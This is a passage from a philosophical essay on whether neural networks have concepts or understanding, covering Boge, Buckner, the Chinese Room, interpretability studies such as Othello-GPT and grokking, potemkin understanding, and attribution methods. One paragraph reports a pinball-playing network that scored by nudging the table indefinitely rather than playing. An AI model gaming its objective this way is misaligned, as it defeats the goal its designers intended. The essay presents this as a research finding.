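Premise 5 is also less decisive than it looks. Boge himself points out that a human body is, biochemically, just a very complex arrangement of molecules, yet it has remarkable abilities. Similarly, a network could work entirely by learned correlations and still have concepts, if the correlations were organised in the right way. The argument therefore depends mostly on the network's mistakes.

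However, mistakes come in degrees. Freiesleben says that a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has learned addition less well, not that she lacks the concept. Yet if we judge only by success on one set of tasks and failure on another, whatever she uses to add might count as a proxy. Boge can reply that her mistake is a gap, whereas a classifier's mistakes involve connections to irrelevant things. He would then need a way to tell gaps from meaningless connections, which is hard, as the smudges show.

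### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. Closer study showed that he was reacting to subtle cues from his trainer. Machine-learning researchers call it a Clever Hans problem when a model succeeds by using a cue that won't work elsewhere, as the wolf classifier did by relying on snow.

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. They found that it moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball passed back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have registered a tilt and ended the game. In Boge's terms, the network had a faulty proxy for the concept of pinball, in which pinball is mostly a game of nudging.

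Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem is the reverse. A network might succeed by using a regularity that holds throughout the data and is very useful for prediction, but for which humans have no concept. Scientists would get accurate predictions without the understanding they usually want from a theory. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, who wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold had improved predictions of a protein's structure from its sequence without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how the two are related.

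SciNet shows why looking inside the network may not solve this. Researchers could recognise damping in one of its units because they already knew about damping and plotted the unit against it. In a field whose basic quantities nobody has discovered, they would not know what to plot the units against.

The two problems can also be hard to tell apart. Buckner suggests that some of the patterns networks use are artefacts, which are systematic effects of how an instrument or network processes its data. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener would conclude that the horn had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Similarly, a pattern in a network could predict well and still mislead scientists until they knew where it came from.

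### Could the network tell us what it found?

Boge thinks that functional concept proxies make the Actually Smart Hans problem worse. A system with real concepts would probably also have the communication skills to teach researchers what it had found, while one with only proxies would probably give reasons that sounded like nonsense, even if its predictions were based on valuable information. His example is PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 that produced chains of reasoning for its answers. He mentions the worry that its developers had shown only the good ones.

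The first half of this claim does not follow from his modest notion of a concept, since Camp's dog has a concept of a threat and can't explain it to anyone. To communicate a finding, a system also needs a language, and its words have to depend on the internal state that holds the finding.

Lacking a concept does not rule out communication either. By Boge's account, SciNet had only proxies, yet researchers still learned from its units which two quantities mattered. A language model with a proxy for some unnamed regularity might list cases that have it and similar cases that lack it, and people could try to learn the category from those. The model would need some way to get from its internal state to the right examples, but not the whole network of connections that Boge requires of a concept. Another obstacle is that the listeners would lack the concept even if the model had it. Boge's claim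 is plausible for a network that outputs only labels or particle masses, but much less certain for one that outputs text.

### Buckner's reply

Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that image networks perform a real form of abstraction. He starts from a puzzle in John Locke, who wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "neither equilateral, equicrural, nor scalenon; but all and none of these at once". Buckner answers that the mind needs a way to transform what it perceives so that all triangles end up close together and away from squares, rather than a picture of an impossible triangle.

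Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, form abstract representations in stages. In the first stage, each unit detects a simple feature, such as an edge, in a particular place and orientation. A pooling unit takes several neighbouring detectors and passes on only the highest value, which indicates that there is an edge somewhere in that area. The next layer combines these results into angles, and later layers combine angles into shapes. Exact position matters less at each stage. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. He counts one format as more abstract than another, for a range of tasks, if it copes better with variation irrelevant to those tasks, such as the viewpoint in a photograph of a chair.

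Chairs became a test case because Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, had complained that no AI program could find them in arbitrary pictures. In a standard set of 11,530 photographs containing 20 kinds of object, chairs were the hardest to recognise, but several networks still reached an accuracy of 50 to 70%. Related networks could generate new chairs seen from different angles. The ability is not limited to vision. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, received board positions as symbols. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the best earlier programs, even with its look-ahead search switched off.

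This is strong evidence that networks do more than memorise pictures, but it does not refute Boge. Buckner claims only that networks form "subjective category representations", not that they have concepts in the sense that requires shared, objective standards of correctness. Newen and Bartels also require more for having a concept than the ability to group varied stimuli under one heading, which may be all a chair detector does. Buckner makes a bigger claim in his later book, which *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) summarises as the view that suitably built and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal mental faculties.

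Buckner's other objection is that critics compare networks with an idealised human. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he calls this bias "anthropofabulation". People also misread altered images if they see them only briefly. Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked which label a computer would choose, and the participants guessed correctly far more often than chance. They may have seen the object the network labelled while knowing that it was not really there, as someone can see a dog in a cloud. Boge answers that these images are a selected subset, and that many others fool networks in ways no human would predict. He seems right, but the human results show that a strange mistake does not by itself prove that a system lacks a concept.

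### Applying the criteria to current language models

Most of this evidence concerns networks that handle images or physics data. Boge expected that attributing concepts would become "a lot more defensible" once models could take several kinds of input, and Buckner's 2021 paper leaves language aside. A January 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, argues that current language models still succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural mind. This could mean that the models have only proxies, or that they have concepts with unfamiliar gaps, so each criterion needs to be checked separately.

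The evidence for recombination is fairly good. Swapping Texas for California in Claude Haiku 3.5 put different individuals into the same role, as with Camp's dogs. Fluent new sentences are weaker evidence, because a model could combine words without combining anything they stand for.

The same experiment is relevant to independence from the stimulus, because the Texas feature became active even though the question mentioned Dallas but not Texas. Shea (2022) describes a more demanding ability, which is to think something through without any current stimulus prompting it. A language model needs an input to start computing, but it can then continue from its own text for a long time. Whether this counts as the ability Shea describes depends on whether the model's own words are a stimulus.

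A language model can easily generate the statements that red contrasts with green and that a red thing can be round. This is less impressive than Alex's performance, because the model's training text contains many sentences about colours and shapes. A fairer test would use invented objects and properties. Even then, correct answers might not show that a model has the concepts. Vafa's Manhattan model produced good routes despite its impossible map, though a model trained on more than street directions might do better.

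The stability of a concept is harder to judge. When GPT-5.2 reversed its choice in the car dilemma, its concept of an active measure may have shifted, or it may just as well have kept the concept and ignored the principle, as people sometimes do.

Boge argues that training towards one objective can't produce the openness to revision that concepts have, and contrasts such training with a person who practises arithmetic and then the guitar. This argument seems hasty for language models, because predicting the next word across a huge range of text involves both arithmetic and music. A model can also adopt a new definition during a conversation and reason with it. But its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the revision is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores the text or trains the model again, whereas a student of epigenetics keeps what she has learned.

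Models also partly meet Newen and Bartels' condition about detecting one's own mistakes. Reasoning models often write that an earlier step was wrong and redo it. This counts as detection only if the correction results from checking the step, and a model could also write this because its training text is full of people correcting themselves.

The stricter accounts leave open whether language models have concepts. Models produce language, but Brandom would still ask whether they grasp what follows from what they say. If having a concept requires consciousness, the question stays open until someone can establish whether a model is conscious.

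## Understanding a concept

Understanding comes in degrees, and it seems to require more than having a concept. Boge's biology students had a thin concept of epigenetics on the first day of the course and understood it much better by the end. Someone who understands falling objects can work out how much farther an object would travel if it fell for longer, or how its fall would differ on the Moon.

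Researchers often write that a model understands something without saying what they would count as understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) ask them to name the system, the target and the account of understanding they mean. Naming the system matters because "Does GPT-4 understand logic problems?" may have a different answer from "Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems?"

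### Inner models and abilities

On a model-based account, a system understands a target if it has internal structures, such as representations or algorithms, that capture how the target works. On an ability-based account, it understands the target if it has the relevant abilities, such as making predictions, solving problems or answering what-if questions. Either account can add a requirement about the system's history (the right causal connection to the target) or its subjective experience.

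Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores observed distances for a finite list of times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION calculates

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than an observation. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

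If understanding is just performance on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But researchers usually treat a test as a sample of a wider ability, which they check on cases the system has not met. Suppose LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks both programs about a fall of 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has no answer. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, which is slightly too far because it ignores air resistance. If understanding is an ability that includes generalisation, EQUATION understands more, despite its lower score.

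On a model-based account, EQUATION counts as understanding more than LOOK-UP without any further test, because its formula explicitly represents how distance depends on time. LOOK-UP's table contains that relationship only implicitly. An engineer could adapt EQUATION to the Moon by changing $g$, whereas LOOK-UP would need a new set of observations.

The comparison is less clear if understanding also requires a certain history. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to real falling objects, but it is doubtful that it understands gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from. Requiring experience does not separate the two programs, since presumably neither has any.

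Both main accounts of understanding have a well-known difficulty. For representation-based accounts, it is that a system can represent a concept without using it properly. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while she regularly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that she understands it. Similarly, a muzzle direction that a wolf classifier never uses would probably not amount to an understanding of muzzles. For ability-based accounts, the difficulty is that any finite set of test results is consistent with several abilities. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can narrow down the possibilities, but looking inside the program may identify the right one faster. So even someone who thinks that understanding consists of abilities has a reason to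 study a model's internal structure as evidence.

### The Chinese Room and Block's machine

Two philosophers' thought experiments from around 1980 challenge ability-based accounts. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. She receives messages in Chinese and follows the book to produce suitable replies. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle says nobody does. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could pass for an intelligent speaker without working anything out.

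Block's machine is LOOK-UP with a table large enough to cover every conversation within the limit. The usual reply is that nobody could build it, because the number of possible conversations grows so fast with their length that the table would not fit in the universe. Any real machine that converses that well must therefore be doing something else. Block answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That seems right, but behaviour is still good evidence about machines that people can build.

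The best-known reply to Searle is that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese even though the person does not. Chen and colleagues allow for this when they say that a "distributed system" might understand something that none of its parts understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and work outdoors, and she still wouldn't understand a word. His critics respond that she would then be running a second system in her head, and that this system might understand Chinese even if she doesn't. Another reply is to put the room inside a robot, with cameras and limbs that connect the symbols to the things they stand for. This amounts to adding a history requirement. Searle thought that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

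On a model-based account, whether the room understands Chinese depends largely on what is in the book. If the book only pairs messages with replies, the room works like Block's machine. If the instructions have the person build a record of who did what to whom and use it to work out the reply, the system has an internal model that might count as understanding. Searle meant his argument to cover every program, including that one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the argument appeals to people partly because speaking Chinese feels different from following instructions. Someone who thinks understanding requires that feeling can agree with Searle whatever the book contains.

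### Three tiers of understanding

Critics of language models often compare them to Block's machine. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reply with evidence about the models' internal workings. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers.

The first tier, conceptual understanding, connects the different ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, and activates most strongly only for that bridge. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing the bridge. This doesn't settle whether the feature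 is a concept or one of Boge's proxies, so "understanding" may be a generous name for this tier.

State-of-the-world understanding, the second tier, connects features to each other in ways that reflect facts. A model might link its feature for Marie Curie to its feature for physicists. It can also track a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. This small language model learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or seeing a board. Tracking the board is hard because one move can flip many discs to the other colour. Li and colleagues (2023) withheld from training every game that began with a certain opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still chose legal moves in those games.

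Their probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but only if the probes were non-linear. Nanda and colleagues later got nearly perfect results from linear probes by asking whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. Both teams also changed the model's internal board, for example by flipping a disc, and the model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. But the model seemed to rely less on its internal board late in a game, when simpler rules of thumb may have been enough.

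### From memorised table to calculation

The third tier is principled understanding, in which a model finds a rule that connects many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is another small network, which Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13.

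The network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest, as LOOK-UP would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

By then the network was calculating the answers using angles. It treated each number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It then combined the two inputs by the standard rule for adding angles:

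$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

A similar formula gives the sine. Finally, it scored every candidate answer $c$ by how closely it matched the combined angle, roughly as

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

This is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network doesn't need a separate division step, because 126 steps around a 113-step circle end at the same point as 13 steps.

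A single circle would separate neighbouring answers only slightly, so the network used five. Two are enough to see why this helps. For 55 + 71, circles with $k = 1$ and $k = 20$ would give these scores:

| Candidate answer | $k = 1$ | $k = 20$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

The numbers 13 and 14 are at almost the same point on the slow circle, and 13 and 30 are at almost the same point on the fast one, so only 13 scores highly on both.

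Nanda and colleagues ablated the calculating circuit at different points in training, and separately ablated everything else. They found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then formed the circuit while it still had the memorised answers, and then lost those answers. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so keeping both the circuit and the memorised answers increased the penalty.

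Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked in the last phase, after the circuit had formed. The model-based and ability-based accounts agree about whether the network understands modular addition at the beginning and end of training. In between, the network had a working circuit but still got most unseen pairs wrong, so it already had some understanding on a model-based account but very little on an ability-based one.

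Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, repeated the experiment with a slightly different network and 60% of the pairs, and saw the same late jump. The network's scores also had the simple wave pattern expected if they depended on the sum of the two inputs. He adds that none of this suggests a general grasp of arithmetic.

### Parallel mechanisms and fractured understanding

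Large models rarely use only one method. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at around 92, while others work out its final digits. Combining these results gives 95. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text and crude shortcuts to circuits that implement a principle.

In some models, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". Merullo and colleagues partly separated the two kinds of mechanism by removing weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The model then got much worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning remained largely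 intact.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too. But they argue that people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler principles that cover more cases, and that this is why we trust them. Even a long run of correct answers from a language model does not show whether it used a principle or a collection of shortcuts.

Freeborn explains why such mixtures are common. In his account, a system has systematic understanding of some property if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, if stable rules link the model to the target, and if the system can derive roughly correct predictions from it. He separates tracking from memorising by comparing lengths of description:

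$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

$L(D)$ is the length of the data written out in full, $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. LOOK-UP's table is about as long as its data, so it saves nothing. EQUATION needs one line plus some corrections for air resistance. Saving space is not enough, though, because "Snow means wolf" is a very short description of Ribeiro and colleagues' 20 photographs but doesn't hold for wolves in general.

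According to Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep networks often have real systematic understanding, but it is a patchwork. Each piece works in its own region, few principles connect the pieces, and the network's internal variables rarely match the natural ones for the subject. A small change to an input can therefore move it from a piece that works to one that doesn't. He gives three reasons for the patchwork: flexible networks can represent one, gradient descent tends to find one before anything more unified, and once the error is low there is little pressure to reorganise. In networks trained on modular addition, weight decay supplied that pressure, and there was also a simple rule to find.

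Freeborn illustrates the problem with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One system learned to draw smooth curves of the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the observations and filled the gaps between them, but it had no representation of an orbit. A second system had to predict the positions using an elliptical orbit. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096 (the modern value is about 0.093), and its period at 687.05 days, which is almost exactly right. This system seems to understand much more, but he had given it the idea of an ellipse.

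His examples are mostly small networks with well-defined subjects. He says language models raise two separate questions, whether they understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world. The mixed mechanisms in Claude 3.5 fit his hypothesis, but we can't tell from them how fractured its understanding of any particular subject is.

### Potemkin understanding

Teachers often ask students to define a concept, because a student who can define it can usually apply it too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't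 rhyme.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who misunderstands a concept will get at least one of its keystone questions wrong. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake, so asking for a definition exposes the misunderstanding.

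The guarantee covers only interpretations in $F_h$. A model might have an interpretation that no person would have. For example, it might define a haiku correctly but accept poems that break the definition. A test that works for people is therefore valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. When a model passes the keystone questions but has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. This could happen because a model's training text contains many good definitions that it could learn to reproduce. The same worry applies to professional exams. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a human candidate's high score usually goes with experience and abilities that the model may not have.

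The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone was a definition of each concept, and 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions were correct. The models then classified examples, generated new ones under constraints, and edited examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share, so 100% means the model did no better than guessing.

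| Model | Classify (doubled) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 57% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 49% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 66% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 55% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. The doubled rate of disagreement was 64% for GPT-4o and 61% for Claude-3.5, but only 4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for o3-mini, both reasoning models. They conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. That conclusion fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but failed 52% of the editing questions. Its failures suggest that it made a consistent mistake or that the questions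 were just difficult.

A third test began with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions and answered them, making some answers slightly wrong on request, and later graded the answers. Its grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers doubled this to 62% and call the result a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, arguing that either the answer or the grade must show a misunderstanding. This doesn't follow, because a model may miscount cousins, for example, and still understand what a cousin is.

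### Criticisms and newer tests

The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that plenty of people can recite a memorised definition without being able to apply it. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection and simulated longer keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. The models did only modestly better on further questions. The objection still counts against the claim that no human would define a concept correctly but fail to apply it.

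According to the post, doubling the rates also makes them look bigger and harder to interpret. The models actually misclassified about 27 or 28 examples in 100, which is a lot for concepts they could define but sounds much lower than 55%. The 40% rates for generating and editing don't have this problem.

Some of the questions were also hard or open to dispute. One asked for a game with a 3×3 table of payoffs, no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player could do better without another doing worse). Someone who understood the concept could easily make a mistake. The psychological examples came from Reddit posts, which three psychologists labelled by majority vote, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the psychologist who was outvoted. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the concern about difficulty by giving examples of mistakes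 that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Scores from people on the same questions would have answered it better.

The seven models are now old, and newer studies have used different tasks. *PotARCin* (2026) tested five models on puzzles in which they had to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. Each model defined the rule by writing a program, so the researchers could compare its other answers with its own definition. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the answer matched the program only 21.1% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17.1% on another. This rules out the explanation that the models were consistently applying a mistaken rule. But a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, so the low percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

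*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gives a better idea of the trend. The researchers took calculations that a model could do and changed the conditions so that the standard method no longer applied. Across nine combinations of model and settings, the failure rate on the changed calculations ranged from 36% for the weakest to 3% for the strongest. Turning on reasoning narrowed the gap for every model but didn't close it. In the clearest case, seven of the nine combinations gave the exact wrong answer the researchers had predicted from the shortcut. Some mistakes looked just like potemkins. A model might correctly describe a quantity in its comments as an average over a layer, then use it in the calculation as if it were a flow through the surface.

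The gap between stating a concept and applying it seems to be shrinking, at least for this kind of task. But a correct definition is still weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. A model that usually applies a concept correctly can also miss the cases where the usual method fails.

### Skill without explanation

Conversely, a person may understand something without being able to explain it fully. Freeborn writes that some physicists can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations while it is in the air. They use an internal model of how balls move, which they could not write down and which would probably fail on the Moon. Chess grandmasters rely on recognising patterns in a position and cannot fully put into words what guides their choice of move. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called this knowing how, as opposed to knowing that. Freeborn counts it as real understanding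 and suspects that much of what people understand is like this.

The small networks are in a similar position. Othello-GPT tracks the board but can output only moves, and the modular-addition network can output only a number from 0 to 112. Another of Freeborn's networks learned the shape of a ring doughnut from numerical values at separate points in space. The surface it produced had exactly one hole, although nobody had given it any information about holes. Each network understands something on a model-based account, but on an ability-based account it has the skill without the further ability to explain it.

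People had to explain these networks from outside. A language model has the words it would need to explain its own concepts, but given the potemkin results, its explanation of a concept has to be checked against how it uses the concept.

### When a model proves something new

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

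On an ability-based account, this is strong evidence of understanding, because no table of existing proofs contained the answer and the models had to do something LOOK-UP cannot do. But it is evidence of one particular ability. A mathematician who understood the proof could also say which assumptions matter and what would happen without them, so it would be worth testing the models on such questions too.

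On a model-based account, the evidence of understanding is indirect. The Lean version establishes that the proof is correct, whatever process produced it. The models may have grasped a unifying idea, or they may have combined many partial methods and kept what worked. To find out which, researchers would have to study the models' internal mechanisms, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

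The idea that understanding a concept requires the right causal history is hard to apply to numbers, because mathematicians have no causal contact with them either. Mathematicians learn from teachers, texts and practice, and a model's training is at least partly similar. If understanding also requires experience, the proof doesn't settle whether the model understands.

Scientific understanding, in Freeborn's ideal, is symbolic, derives results from more basic ones and unifies many cases under a few principles. The published proof does well by this standard. Others can check and reuse its symbolic argument, and it implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Mathematicians who study the proof can gain this kind of understanding even if the models that produced it have only a patchwork understanding.

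## Feature attribution and what it leaves out

The most common tools for explaining a network from outside are feature attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to one of the output scores. These parts, called features, may be pixels, larger regions of a photograph, words, or entries in a loan application. In the discussion of sparse autoencoders, "feature" meant something inside the network.

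Ribeiro and colleagues produced their highlighted photographs with LIME, an attribution method that hides different regions of a photograph, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Two other methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, have mathematical arguments for the particular way they calculate contributions.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

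The gradient of a score $F$ with respect to an input $x_i$, written $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which $F$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Researchers can calculate it for every pixel and display the results as an image, called a saliency map.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how gradients can mislead, using a network with a single input:

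$$F(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The score rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the input seems to contribute nothing, even though reducing it to 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

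$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by axioms, which are properties that any attribution ought to have. They had found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. If the score drops when someone scrambles the highest-rated pixels, for example, the reason may be that the network has never seen such a strange picture. Their axioms include:

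- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity.** If one network's score is a weighted sum of two others', so are its attributions.
- **Dummy.** An input that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions.

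Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives a method that satisfies the first four. The straight line is the only single path that always satisfies the fifth as well.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who have worked together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of attribution methods on them, called SHAP. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and there are $n$ features in all, feature $i$ gets

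$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to the features already present. The fraction weights these amounts so that $\phi_i$ is their average over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a photograph of a wolf has two features, the snow and the muzzle, and a classifier gives "wolf" these scores when we cover one, both or neither:

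| Visible | Score for "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Snow only | 0.6 |
| Muzzle only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the snow is uncovered first, it adds 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it is uncovered second, it adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The muzzle adds 0.2 when it is uncovered first and 0.3 when it is uncovered second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the full photograph and the covered one.

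Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy, which is another name for completeness. They also require that a missing feature get zero attribution, and that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features. Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy all three properties.

The result is unique only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. We could cover the snow with grey, or replace it with backgrounds from other photographs, and the four scores would probably change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count five such choices that different methods make, often without stating them, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in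 which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, even though both are justified by axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network whose score is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because the score equals the first input at every point on the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

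### Two networks with the same attributions

Suppose two networks both produce the four scores in the table. One has learned to recognise winter scenes, so frost or a frozen lake would raise its score as snow does. The other has learned to recognise white texture. Their scores are the same, so their Shapley values are too, at 0.55 for the snow and 0.25 for the muzzle. But the networks have learned different categories and would treat a husky on white sand differently.

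The formula makes this unavoidable. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for the versions of the input that the covering produces, and no version of this photograph contains sand. Kumar and Ahuja complain more generally, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, that attribution heatmaps show where a model attends but not what it recognises there.

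Someone could tell the networks apart by computing attributions for more photographs. In a photograph with white sand, the sand would get credit for the second network's output and little for the first's. But that person would first have to suspect the difference and find such a photograph, and then they could see the difference from the two outputs without computing attributions. Gradients and integrated gradients use more than four scores, so their maps for the original photograph might differ a little between the networks. The maps would still show only different numbers over the same patch of snow, without labeling them "winter" or "white".

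Under the axiom of implementation invariance, two networks that give the same output for every possible photograph must get identical attributions, even if one calculates its answer from a general rule and the other looks it up in a huge table. Sundararajan and colleagues sensibly adopt this axiom because training can reach either set of weights by chance, and they want to attribute the output to the inputs rather than to the details of the network. But any account of which concepts a network uses must be able to distinguish such networks, so a method that satisfies the axiom can't provide one.

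Attributions also lose information about how features combine. In the table, the snow and the muzzle together add 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and each Shapley value includes half of this extra. A network with scores of 0.1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.9, in which the two features don't interact, would have the same Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.25.

### Sanity checks with random weights

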